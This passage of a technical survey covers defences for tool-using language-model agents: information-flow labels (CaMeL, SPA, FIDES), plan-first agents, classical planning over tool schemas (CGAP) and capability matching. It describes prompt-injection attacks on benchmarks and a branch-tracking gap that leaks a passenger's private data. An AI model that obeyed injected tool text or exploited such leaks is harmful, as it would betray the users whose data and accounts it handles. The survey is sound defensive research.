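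Such a policy can express rules that two-level labels can't, like "send this itinerary only to people who may already read it". However, Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on somebody writing each tool's policy correctly. CaMeL checks each call as it reaches it, so it may block a call after carrying out earlier steps of the plan. For an agent that cancels a flight and then refunds it, SPA's check before the first step is safer.

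Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in how CaMeL tracks branches. It raises a variable's label only on the branch that actually runs. This is a version of their example, with the passenger's record as the private data:

```
flag = True
other = True
if record.wheelchair:
    other = False
if other:
    flag = False
```

If the passenger uses a wheelchair, the last line never runs and `flag` stays true. Otherwise, `flag` becomes false. Its label is public in both cases, so the plan could send it to anybody, revealing whether the passenger uses a wheelchair. SPA's language doesn't allow this program, because it gives each variable only one value and discards whatever a branch creates.

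CaMeL also retries failed attempts in an outer loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, so each retry can leak one bit. SPA avoids this by never telling the planner that a check failed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and inherits its gap in branch tracking. It also lets untrusted data choose between the branches of a fixed plan, so an outsider may still influence what the agent does without being able to rewrite the plan.

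### FIDES and the planner's whole context

CaMeL and SPA keep tool results away from the planner altogether. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary loop in which the model picks one call after another, and labels the planner's whole context. If the planner reads one untrusted email, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every later call the planner proposes.

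To keep the first email from changing the context's label, FIDES stores any result that would change the label in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query an isolated model about its contents. It can also read the contents itself if necessary, but FIDES then blocks calls that require a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls solves it regardless of the data. "Send my last three emails to my assistant" is such a task, and the planner can complete it without reading the emails. "Do whatever Blue Travel's email asks" is data-dependent. For tasks in between, FIDES can also record how much information an answer could carry. A yes or no from the isolated model carries one bit, and a policy may allow that much influence where it would block free text.

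FIDES uses two main rules. A call with serious consequences needs a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. For calls that send data out, a designer can allow any call that satisfies either rule. *Flowsh* (2026), which brings the same labels to a command shell, explains that the agent may then send data to somebody outside the permitted group only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.

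FIDES can also set different requirements for different arguments, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but not its text. SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted `reason` would block a cancellation even if the ID came from the customer. But FIDES doesn't track what an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes, as in the hotel example. Costa and colleagues consider full tracking too restrictive to be practical. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

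### Type checking in place of a small language

Plans can also be made checkable without restricting them to a small language. In Pact, a plan language from 2026, questions to the user, tool calls and model calls are all typed expressions. A type checker can then catch a plan that passes a whole email to a tool that expects a reservation ID, whereas SPA checks arguments against a tool's schema only when it makes the call. A model can also add new pieces to a Pact plan during the run. Pact checks each piece against the program around it and has a recovery mechanism for pieces that fail. Its developers report that this cut output to about a third and halved the running time compared with a version that relied on assertions. These efficiency gains don't show that the plans were safer.

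*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) has agents write code in Haskell, a strictly typed language, and runs the code only if it passes the type checker. The code can start other agents, and the types enforce the parent agent's policy on each of them. For this to work, everything around the model, including the code that retries after errors, has to be written in the same language.

Types can let agents write plans in a much richer language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL forbids plans to define their own functions, because precisely analyzing how data flows through them can take exponential time. The paper's own system lets agents write full Scala. Each value's type declares what the value can access, so the type checker can examine one piece of code at a time. For example, a function that processes private data is not allowed to print, write files or use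 the network.

### What the checks cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks. In some runs, the tool results contain text meant to redirect the agent. The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the text succeeds in redirecting it.

| SPA, planner sees the installed tools | Without flow checks | With flow checks |
|---|---|---|
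| Tasks completed, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Attack success rate | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Runs that reached execution | about 81% | about 37% |
| Runs rejected by the flow checks | | about 53% |

The checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the protection seems to come from fixing the plan in advance, since very few attacks succeeded even without the checks. But the tests didn't include a step-by-step agent for comparison, so they don't show how large that protection was. In all four successful attacks, the isolated model's output reached a tool that should have accepted only trusted data, which the flow checks are designed to prevent.

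As in the airline example, most rejections occurred because a tool's untrusted output was used as an argument to a tool that requires trusted data. Many ordinary requests involve this data flow. Completion fell by 25 to 35 percentage points in the office, chat and travel tasks, but by only 6 points in banking. The banking figure may understate the loss, because five of the 16 banking tasks count as completed if the agent does nothing.

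Saving results between requests worked better. Girrens and Wang split the same tasks over several requests, so that later plans needed earlier results. The planner saw only descriptions of the saved results, but it chose to retrieve an available result in 95.4% of cases without flow checks and 89.9% with them. Showing it the saved values as well raised task completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

All these tests used one small model, gpt-5.4-nano. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but it couldn't make an email trustworthy. It might avoid some rejections if its prompt included the rules, which SPA's published prompt doesn't. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tried giving the planner the rules in FIDES. Their planner, PRUDENTIA, receives each tool's policy and the label of its own context. It can also ask the user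 to vouch for a piece of data. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten calls, as FIDES would require.

They also question how researchers usually measure the cost. A test like SPA's counts every rejected plan as a failure, but many real agents ask a person before any serious action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without asking anybody, and how many approvals it needed in all. These are the results with o3-mini:

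| Agent | Completed without any approval | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every serious call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same with labels, asking only if a check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, flow checks save work because they identify the calls that don't need a person's approval. This holds only if the approval was meant only to guard against attacks. Labels don't show whether the model misunderstood the request, so an airline might still want the customer to confirm a cancellation that passes every check.

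How much policy checks reduce task completion also depends on the design. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's checks halve the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many as CaMeL does without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also give a computer-checked proof that the language it runs on tracks labels correctly. They tested the agent only on banking, where SPA's checks also reduced task completion the least.

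### Can a fixed plan react to what it finds?

An agent often learns what to do next from what it has just found. A plan written in advance can handle some of this. Variables, like ReWOO's placeholders, let a step use a result that doesn't exist yet. Conditions cover the cases the planner can foresee, and the isolated model can turn messy text into a value the next step can use.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared planning one call at a time with writing the whole plan first and revising it only when a call failed. They tested four models on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or Wikipedia, changing only the planning method. Neither method was consistently more accurate, even on questions with long chains of dependent calls, but planning one call at a time generally used two to three times as many tokens.

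There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash did 15 to 17 percentage points better with whole plans on two of the database sets, while Qwen3 did 10 points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions. Part of Gemini's trouble with working step by step was repetition. On one database set, 29.3% of its step-by-step runs repeated a call with the same arguments, compared with 1.9% of its whole-plan runs. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan pushes a model to try something different.

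These results don't fully support SPA, because the whole-plan agents could revise their plans up to eight times, while SPA agents can't revise theirs. To revise a plan, the planner has to read what the tools returned, which SPA prevents. The questions also only involved reading, so a failed plan did no damage.

*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) lets the model revise its plan once. The model writes the plan along with rules for adjusting it, and ordinary code carries it out. The code then computes a trust score, which starts at 1 and drops for failed calls, empty results and other signs of trouble. If the score is too low, or a call has failed beyond recovery, the model may revise the plan. The model writes the answer in a final call, so it runs two or three times, however long the plan is. If the original plan has $L$ steps, the revised one has $L'$, and each step allows $n$ retries, the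 agent makes at most $(L + L')(1 + n)$ tool calls. For two five-step plans with one retry per step, the limit is 20 calls.

Enabe compared this method with ReAct on six sets of questions and four models, and it scored higher in 16 of the 24 combinations:

| Questions | Average lead over ReAct, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| NQ-Open, real search queries | +29.2 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | +26.5 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | +12.9 |
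| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | +7.0 |
| AQuA-RAT, algebra | −12.0 |
| HotPotQA, questions that need several articles | −13.2 |

Each score comes from one run of 50 questions, so a gap of less than about ten points in a single comparison could be due to chance. The largest leads also look suspicious because ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none of the 50 search queries right, which suggests a problem with the setup or the exact-match scoring.

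The loss on HotPotQA is easier to believe, because the right second search often depends on what the first one finds. Otani and colleagues used questions from the same source and mostly found no such gap. One likely reason is that their search tool returned a short answer that the next call could use directly, whereas Enabe's agents searched Wikipedia directly and could repair the plan only once. So a fixed plan may work or fail on the same question depending on how easily the next call can use the tools' results.

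Repairing a plan is also riskier when its tools have side effects, because Enabe's system runs the repaired plan from the first step and could repeat a refund the original plan already made.

Whole plans therefore suit tasks whose steps somebody could list beforehand, such as cancelling a flight or answering a question from a known database. Step-by-step planning suits exploration, such as finding a bug in unfamiliar code or working out why the airline charged a customer twice. An agent could combine the two approaches by investigating step by step with read-only tools, then writing a fixed plan for the changes. But the planner would have read the untrusted material by then, so under FIDES's rules its plan would also be untrusted, and the customer would have to approve either the material or the changes.

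## Working out the order of steps from requirements and contracts

For all the plans described so far, a language model had to both understand the request and put the calls in a workable order. A classical planner, the kind of search program that PDDL was designed for, can do the ordering if it has the goals and each tool's preconditions and effects. Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning (CGAP), by Shrestha and colleagues, has the model interpret the request and specify where each argument comes from, and uses ordinary code to work out which calls must come before others.

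### Earlier combinations of models and planners

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an expert described the possible actions in PDDL, GPT-4 translated each problem's text into starting facts and a goal, and a planner searched for the solution. On 20 block-stacking problems, GPT-4 alone found a valid plan for 30%, while LLM+P found the shortest plan for 90%. But LLM+P solved none of the problems about painting floor tiles. Most of its failures came from the translation, which could leave out a starting fact, such as which tiles touch, and so make the goal unreachable.

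*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a larger role. In LLM-Modulo, the model writes the whole plan and revises it until external programs, called critics, find no more problems. On standard planning problems, about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans worked. With a plan validator returning errors for up to 15 rounds, success reached 82% on block stacking and 70% on logistics. Kambhampati and colleagues preferred critics to planners partly because a critic can check things that are hard to state in a planner's language, such as whether a holiday includes varied sights.

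In the planning problems above, the validator and the planner both relied on formal descriptions of the actions, and LLM+P also needed every starting fact. A tool-using agent usually has neither formal descriptions of its actions nor a complete set of starting facts.

### Turning a tool catalogue into a planning problem

CGAP derives its actions from the schemas. It calls each input or output name a field, and tracks one fact per field. $\text{Available}(p)$ is true if some value for field $p$ has a source, either in a user's message or in a tool's reply. For a tool $c$ with required inputs $\text{In}(c)$ and possible outputs $\text{Out}(c)$, the compiled action has these preconditions, added facts and deleted facts:

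$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pre} &= \{\text{Available}(p) : p \in \text{In}(c)\} \cup K_c^{\text{pre}} \\
\text{add} &= \{\text{Available}(p) : p \in \text{Out}(c)\} \cup K_c^{+} \\
\text{del} &= K_c^{-}
\end{aligned}$$

The three $K$ sets contain optional conditions and effects that a developer adds by hand, such as "cellular service is on". If a tool has no output schema, the compiler infers its outputs from the documentation or from the tool's name, so `get_balance` would supply `balance`. The compiler applies a fixed list of synonyms and then requires names to match exactly, so a tool that returns `lat` can supply another tool's `latitude` only if the list equates the two.

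The model then turns the request into a list of operations, one for each result the user wants. Each operation specifies a tool, the entity and time the user asked about, and the passage that expresses the request. The list doesn't include preparatory steps. Each operation $i$ gets its own copy of the tool's action, and only that copy can make the fact $\text{Success}(i)$ true. The planner's goal is to make all these facts true. An old forecast in the conversation therefore can't count as a newly requested one, although the new call can reuse the coordinates used for the old one.

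CGAP finds a plan by breadth-first search. It starts from the facts that hold now, tries every action whose preconditions are met, then every action that could follow those, and so on until all the goals hold. The search covers shorter sequences before longer ones, so the plan it returns is as short as possible. It stops after examining 2,048 states. Each independent result doubles the number of combinations of finished and unfinished results, so a request for twelve separate forecasts has at least $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ states and would exceed the limit.

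### Three forecasts in five planned actions and seven calls

In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a user wants next Monday's weather for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's for Nice alone. The agent has three tools:

| Tool | Fields it needs | Fields it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_city` | city | latitude, longitude |
| `resolve_date` | day | date |
| `forecast` | latitude, longitude, date | the forecast |

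The request supplies a city and a day and contains three operations. The search returns a plan with five actions: one `lookup_city`, one `resolve_date` and three copies of `forecast`. The planner includes only one lookup because its state records that a latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to.

This loss of detail is deliberate. Nobody knows the coordinates before the lookup, so a planner that tracked values would have to predict what the tools return. Tracking only fields also keeps the set of facts the same size however many cities the user mentions. But the real task needs two lookups and two dates, so somebody has to add the missing calls during the run:

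| Call | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. `lookup_city` for Paris | plan |
| 2. `resolve_date` for next Monday | plan |
| 3. `forecast` for Paris on Monday | plan |
| 4. `lookup_city` for Nice | added by the model |
| 5. `forecast` for Nice on Monday | plan |
| 6. `resolve_date` for Tuesday | added by the model |
| 7. `forecast` for Nice on Tuesday | plan |

At each point, the model can carry out the next planned action, propose extra supporting actions, or stop to explain something or ask the user a question. The model never writes an argument's value. For call 3, it cites the latitude field in the reply to call 1, and code copies the number from there. The code can also convert a value with a function the developer has registered, such as a date converter, or use the developer's default for that argument.

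After call 3, the next planned action is a forecast for Nice, but the only recorded latitude is for Paris, so the model proposes another lookup. The harness accepts up to four extra actions at a time. Each must be able to help supply something that an unfinished operation needs, and none may be one of the requested operations. The lengthened plan must also still be valid from the current state. The lookup for Nice and the later date resolution for Tuesday both meet these conditions.

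The planner would also accept a second lookup for Paris because it can't distinguish between the cities, so the model has to select Nice itself. If the model cites Paris's latitude for the Nice forecast, the harness still makes the call, since the source exists and the number has the right type. CGAP tries to catch this error afterwards with a separate model call that compares the arguments and the reply with the requested operation. $\text{Success}(i)$ becomes true only if the verdict is "supported" and the deterministic checks also pass.

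If the user then writes "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday", the model cancels the Tuesday operation and adds one for Wednesday. The agent already has the coordinates of Nice, so it needs only two more calls.

### What the proofs cover

Shrestha and colleagues prove that several properties hold whatever the model proposes. Every call's preconditions hold in the recorded state when the harness makes the call. Every argument comes from a recorded source or a configured default. Every operation marked as complete has its own successful call, which the verifier accepted. Every turn ends, provided each call finishes or times out, because the harness allows at most 32 decisions and 67 model calls.

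CGAP can also prove that a request is impossible. If the search examines every reachable state without meeting the goals, no sequence of calls that passes the harness's checks can complete the request. A call can add only the facts its action declares, so removing the cities and dates from any successful run leaves a valid abstract plan. If there is no such plan, there can be no successful run. If the search stops at 2,048 states without meeting the goals, the request may still be possible.

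This result applies only to the catalogue as compiled. If one tool returns `lat`, another needs `latitude` and the synonym list doesn't connect them, the search can report that no plan exists when the tools could complete the task. The search can also find a plan that won't work. If two tools both use a field called `id`, one for customers and one for bookings, the planner will accept either value for both. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the search failed to produce a plan in 11% of turns, but Shrestha and colleagues don't report how often it proved that no plan exists and how often it hit the limit.

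No proof shows that a source is the right one. An agent could cite a real booking ID from the customer's message that belongs to the wrong booking. The verifier might notice, but only after the cancellation. The model's final message to the user also isn't guaranteed to be accurate, even when the run went well.

The proofs also don't cover whether the model read the request correctly. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate informal goals from video game testers. Every model got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. This is far more accurate than the PDDL translation that Dantas and colleagues describe, perhaps because these models had to write only goals. CGAP's parser has a similarly narrow job, but even at 96% accuracy it would misread one request in 25, and the planner would then produce a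 valid plan for the wrong task.

### Rules that schemas leave out

Schemas describe how data flows between tools, but the right order often depends on other things. Suppose the airline's customer asks to cancel RES123 for a refund and gives a reason. That request supplies every input `Cancel-Resv` needs. `Refund-Resv` needs an amount, which `Get-Resv` returns. The shortest plan that satisfies the schemas has only these three calls. It doesn't check the flights or the 24-hour limit, and the planner could put the refund before the cancellation.

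A developer could add the missing rules to the $K$ sets. Cancelling would require the agent to have checked the flights and worked out the hours since booking, and refunding would require a cancelled reservation. The shortest plan would then contain all five calls from the original list for RES123, with the cancellation fourth and the refund last.

That plan has no branches, so it works only if the checks pass. In CGAP's tests with a simulated phone, the planner requires only that the agent has looked up a setting, and the harness compares the value with the rule just before the call. The airline's harness could do the same and stop the run before the cancellation if the trip has been partly flown.

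Shrestha and colleagues wrote such rules only for the phone. In their online shop tests, they relied on the shop's tools, which cancel an order only if it is still pending. The airline tool in *GRADUS* doesn't block improper cancellations, so CGAP would need handwritten rules to use it safely.

### Gains over a plain agent

The tests used four benchmarks. ToolSandbox simulates a phone with settings that affect one another, ComplexFuncBench has travel requests, BFCL multi-turn has conversations in which functions or details may be missing, and the retail part of $\tau^2$-bench has a simulated customer who wants to change or return orders. Shrestha and colleagues ran between 114 and 250 tasks from each, three times per task. The plain agent received the same tools and called them in the usual loop. Each cell gives its score and then CGAP's, in per cent:

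| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, average score | 52.3 / 81.2 | 58.6 / 83.1 | 72.4 / 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench, tasks solved | 47.6 / 58.0 | 53.2 / 64.0 | 60.8 / 66.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | 66.0 / 74.9 | 72.2 / 81.3 | 81.9 / 87.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn, tasks solved | 34.0 / 52.0 | 48.0 / 62.0 | 56.5 / 62.5 |
| $\tau^2$-bench retail, tasks solved | 47.4 / 61.4 | 33.3 / 44.7 | 64.9 / 73.7 |

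CGAP did better in all 15 comparisons, by 5.1 to 28.9 percentage points, and none of the differences is easily explained by chance. The gains were smallest with GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models.

CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the plain agent with gpt-oss-20b, so part of its advantage could have come from the extra computation. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with a plain agent that spent a similar number of tokens checking its own work. They also adapted ReWOO, the plan-first agent by Xu and colleagues, and LLMCompiler, the system that runs independent calls in parallel. Finally, they replaced CGAP's search with other ways of planning. These are the results with gpt-oss-20b:

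| Agent | ToolSandbox | State-dependent tasks only | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | $\tau^2$-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 52.3 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| Plain agent with dependency rules as notes | 58.4 | 79.6 | | | |
| Plain agent with self-checks | 57.1 | 68.9 | 50.8 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| ReWOO | 54.1 | 65.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| LLMCompiler | 54.2 | 66.4 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
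| CGAP, model writes the plan | 64.4 | 70.7 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| CGAP, dependency graph | 78.1 | 89.5 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| CGAP, search | 81.2 | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

Extra computation explains little of the gain. Writing a plan first isn't enough either, since ReWOO did no better than the plain agent even though Shrestha and colleagues let it replan and ask questions, which the original can't do. LLMCompiler often produced invalid output, passed wrong arguments or ended its turn too early, and a different adaptation might have done better.

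In the state-dependent tasks, a tool works only if the phone is in a certain state. Sending a message, for example, requires cellular service, which the agent can't switch on in low-battery mode. CGAP had these rules in its planning model, which would be an unfair advantage over an agent that had to discover them. Giving the plain agent the same rules as sentences in its prompt raised its score from 62.8 to 79.6, about halfway to CGAP's 98.4. The rest of the gap comes from how CGAP uses the rules.

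### How much the search contributes

When a model wrote the plan inside CGAP, with everything else unchanged, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points with the two open models. With GPT-5 mini, the changes ranged from +0.1 to −4.8 points, and only the loss on ToolSandbox was clear. So most of GPT-5 mini's gain over the plain agent came from other parts of the system on four of the five measures.

The shared parts include the list of operations, the cited arguments and the verifier. With gpt-oss-20b, removing the citations lowered scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points, and removing the verifier lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7. The same model's score on ToolSandbox tasks with a missing tool rose from 34.2 to 63.6 with CGAP, and to 55.8 when the model wrote the plans itself. The search apparently wasn't the main reason the agent got better at recognising impossible requests, although it can prove that no plan exists.

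Many of the model-written plans were invalid. After one chance at repair, 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended without a valid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. This version of CGAP resembles LLM-Modulo with a single round of criticism, while Kambhampati and colleagues allowed up to 15. More rounds might have closed some of the gap, but they would have used more tokens. They wouldn't have closed all of it, because CGAP with search also led by 9.8 points on tasks where the model never wrote an invalid plan.

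A much simpler program, which uses a dependency graph, kept most of the benefit. It starts from the requested results and works backwards, finding tools that supply the missing inputs until none are missing. It ignores deleted facts, but on three of the benchmarks the compiled actions delete nothing, and there the search had no clear advantage over the graph.

Deletions matter on the phone. Suppose cellular service and low-battery mode are both off, and the user asks the agent to message Ann and switch on low-battery mode. The agent has to switch on cellular service and send the message first. A planner that ignores deletions still treats low-battery mode as off after an action has switched it on, so it may put the steps in the wrong order. Full search beat the graph by 8.9 points on the state-dependent tasks. This evidence comes from one simulated phone and one model, but it is consistent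 with the airline example, where cancelling a booking prevents the agent from changing it later.

### Using dependencies as advice

*ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) also describes planning over available fields, but the agent doesn't have to follow the resulting plan. Its system, ToolGraph, links two tools if one returns a field that the other requires. It also runs some pairs of tools with and without the earlier call and has a model judge whether that call helped. This can reveal dependencies that the schemas omit, but it is risky for tools with irreversible effects.

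At each step the agent proposes four actions, and ToolGraph scores them by how well they lead towards the goal. If $e$ is the set of available fields, an action $a$ that supplies the fields $O_a$ and succeeds with probability $p_a$ gets roughly the value

$$Q(e, a) = \gamma\,\big[\,p_a V(e \cup O_a) + (1 - p_a) V(e)\,\big],$$

where $V$ is the value of the best continuation and $\gamma$, a number below 1, favours short paths. Fields are only ever added, so ToolGraph ignores deletions too. The agent sees the scores and makes the final choice.

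Averaged over two benchmarks and three models, this method solved 59.9% of tasks, compared with 63.6% for an agent without a graph. Ranking tools by their relevance in the same graph gave 62.7%. The path scores are higher for tools that make many other tools usable, whether or not the request needs them. They also don't reflect whether a tool is called with the right argument. When a language model scored the actions instead, given the graph, the path scores and the full conversation, success rose to 71.0%.

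CGAP has the same limitation, since its planner can't distinguish Paris from Nice. The planner still helps, probably because CGAP uses it only to order the tools and leaves the arguments to the model. ToolGraph used the abstract scores to choose between complete calls, which may differ only in their arguments. It's also unclear how much the graph contributed to the 71.0%, because the researchers didn't test the model scorer without the graph, and the scorer was a stronger model than the smallest agent it was used with.

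### Do strong models still need a planner?

The case for a separate planner has weakened since LLM-Modulo. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks and checked every plan with a validator. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, whereas the weather request needs five.

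A strong model will therefore usually find a workable order for an ordinary request, as the small losses with GPT-5 mini also suggest. Classical planners still need less hardware. According to Corrêa and colleagues, they typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of graphics chips. An exhaustive search can also show that the tools can't do what the user wants, whereas a model may fail to find a plan that exists.

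An agent built on a strong model may only need the model to write the plan and a program to check it against the compiled actions. A plan that passes this check is guaranteed to be valid under the contracts, however it was produced. Search is more useful with small, cheap models, and for tasks like the phone example, where one step can undo what another needs.

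## Matching required capabilities to installed tools

CGAP's plans name installed tools, so the airline's plan wouldn't work at another airline whose refund tool has a different name and fields. A plan can instead name only the capabilities it needs, such as "refund a reservation". A separate step, called binding, then chooses an installed tool for each capability. The same plan can work with different tools, and a planner can write it without seeing any of them. But a person or program has to decide whether an installed tool does what the plan needs.

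### When a tool fits

Suppose the plan needs a capability for refunds of up to $500, and the airline has two payment tools:

| | What must hold before | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund capability | the reservation is cancelled and the amount is at most $500 | the customer has the amount within a day |
| `Bank-Pay` | the amount is at most $1,000 | the customer has the amount, within a day up to $500 and within a week above that |
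| `Card-Pay` | the amount is at most $200 | the customer has the amount within an hour |

Let $P_C$ and $Q_C$ be the precondition and postcondition of the capability, and $P_T$ and $Q_T$ those of the tool. The tool is a sound match if

$$P_C \Rightarrow P_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_C \land Q_T \Rightarrow Q_C.$$

In words, the tool must accept every input the capability allows, and for those inputs its result must satisfy everything the capability promises.

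`Bank-Pay` is a sound match because every amount up to $500 is within its limit, and for those amounts the money arrives within a day. `Card-Pay` is faster, but it isn't a sound match because the plan may have to refund $300 and the tool would reject that amount. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) can find such counterexamples if both contracts are written as formulas.

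The rule comes from object-oriented programming. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out when a program can safely use an object of one type in place of another. Their condition on results was slightly stricter, $Q_T \Rightarrow Q_C$. `Bank-Pay` would fail it because it pays large amounts slowly, even though this plan never refunds large amounts.

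Tools seldom use the same fields and units as the plan, so binding usually needs conversion code. If $f$ converts the capability's input $x$ for the tool, and $g$ converts the tool's reply $y$ back, the conditions become

$$P_C(x) \Rightarrow P_T(f(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_C(x) \land Q_T(f(x), y) \Rightarrow Q_C(x, g(y)).$$

If `Bank-Pay` takes amounts in cents, the conversion code has to multiply dollar amounts by 100. Code that copied the number unchanged would turn a $300 refund into a $3 refund, and the tool would accept the call because 300 is a valid number of cents.

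A tool can also do too much. Suppose the airline's cancellation tool refunds the customer automatically. It matches because it does everything the cancellation capability specifies, but the plan's next step then refunds the customer again. The rule catches this only if the capability includes a frame clause such as "no money moves", which the tool's contract must then guarantee. Many contracts omit such guarantees, so a strict matcher would also reject harmless tools.

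### Semantic web services

Researchers tried to automate this kind of matching for web services in the early 2000s. OWL-S, which a group of them submitted to the standards body W3C in 2004, describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. The terms in these descriptions come from ontologies, formal vocabularies that record, for example, that a refund receipt is a kind of financial document. Software could therefore match a request with a service even if the two used different words.

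Exact matches were rare, so matching programs graded the others. In *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (2002), Massimo Paolucci and colleagues used four grades, listed here from best to worst for a request that asks for a refund receipt:

| Output that the service advertises | Grade | Sound match for this output? |
|---|---|---|
| refund receipt | exact | yes |
| financial document, a much broader category | plug-in | no, it could be an invoice |
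| card refund receipt, a narrower category | subsumes | yes |
| seat map | fail | no |

This scheme ranks an unsound match above a sound one. It assumes that a service advertising a broad category offers everything in it, just as a shop that advertises shoes probably sells sandals. That assumption is reasonable for finding candidates, but a plan can't depend on it. The program also compared only inputs and outputs, so it could not have distinguished the two payment tools by their limits.

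The work of annotating services held these systems back. Somebody had to describe every service in a logical language, using a shared ontology, and keep the description up to date. Providers had little reason to do this before customers had software that could use the descriptions, and developers had little reason to write that software while so few services had them. OWL-S never became a W3C standard. SAWSDL, a simpler standard that W3C adopted in 2007, lets providers link parts of a service's description to an ontology but has no fields for preconditions or effects.

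### Factories

Manufacturing still uses explicit capability models, probably because a factory has a limited number of machines and its owner controls them all. Engineers model what each machine provides separately from what a production task requires. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) adds a language model to a planning system based on such models.

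A solver looks for a sequence of provided capabilities that achieves the required one, and chooses values such as positions and depths. If none exists, it returns a set of conflicting conditions. The language model finds the capability the user is asking for, explains the solver's answer and proposes changes to the capability model. The user has to approve each change.

In 23 test cases on a laboratory production system, the assistant fully answered nine of ten questions about the machines. It handled all four feasible planning requests and three of the four infeasible ones. In the other five cases, the user approved changes to the capability model and the solver then found a plan.

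Letting software adjust a requirement can be risky, as the infeasible request that the assistant handled inconsistently shows. The request called for a hole 2 mm deep, but the drilling module accepts only 5 to 10 mm, so the assistant proposed 5 mm. This makes the match succeed, but the customer may have no use for a deeper hole. The request also named a transport destination that the conveyor couldn't reach. In two of five runs, the assistant proposed the starting station as the destination, and the planner dropped the transport step. The resulting plan was valid but didn't do what the user wanted. Human approval helps only if the person notices such changes. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

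### Matching by language model in ACE

Few tools outside factories have such careful descriptions, but a language model can compare descriptions in ordinary prose. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, built a system around this ability. ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, and its "apps" are tools with a prose description and a schema. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A model reads only the user's request and invents abstract apps, each with a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs. For "load file.txt and summarise it", these could be `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`.
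2. A model writes a plan that uses these apps, in a restricted form of Python.
3. ACE shortlists installed apps with similar descriptions. A model then considers one abstract app and one installed app at a time, answers yes or no, and writes conversion code for each yes.
4. ACE checks the flow of data through the plan against secrecy labels, much as SPA does, and rejects combinations of apps that break the rules. If one combination needs only some of the privileges that another needs, such as file access without network access, ACE prefers it.
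5. ACE runs the plan, with each app in its own isolated container.

Because the planner never sees the installed apps, a false description can't change the plan. Judging each pair separately also prevents one app's description from influencing whether ACE accepts another.

A match in ACE guarantees much less than a match under the matching rule. ACE's prompt tells the model to compare descriptions and fields and to "try to match the tools if at all possible". It even allows the model to treat a field called `name` as compatible with one called `id`. The prompt doesn't mention limits or guarantees, so ACE would probably accept both payment tools for the refund, even though `Card-Pay` can't refund more than $200.

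#### ACE's results

Li and colleagues tested ACE on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a security benchmark. ACE never ran an app that the benchmark counts as a security failure, whichever model they used. How often it ran the right app varied more:

| Planning model | Matching model | Right app matched | Matched app ran without error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
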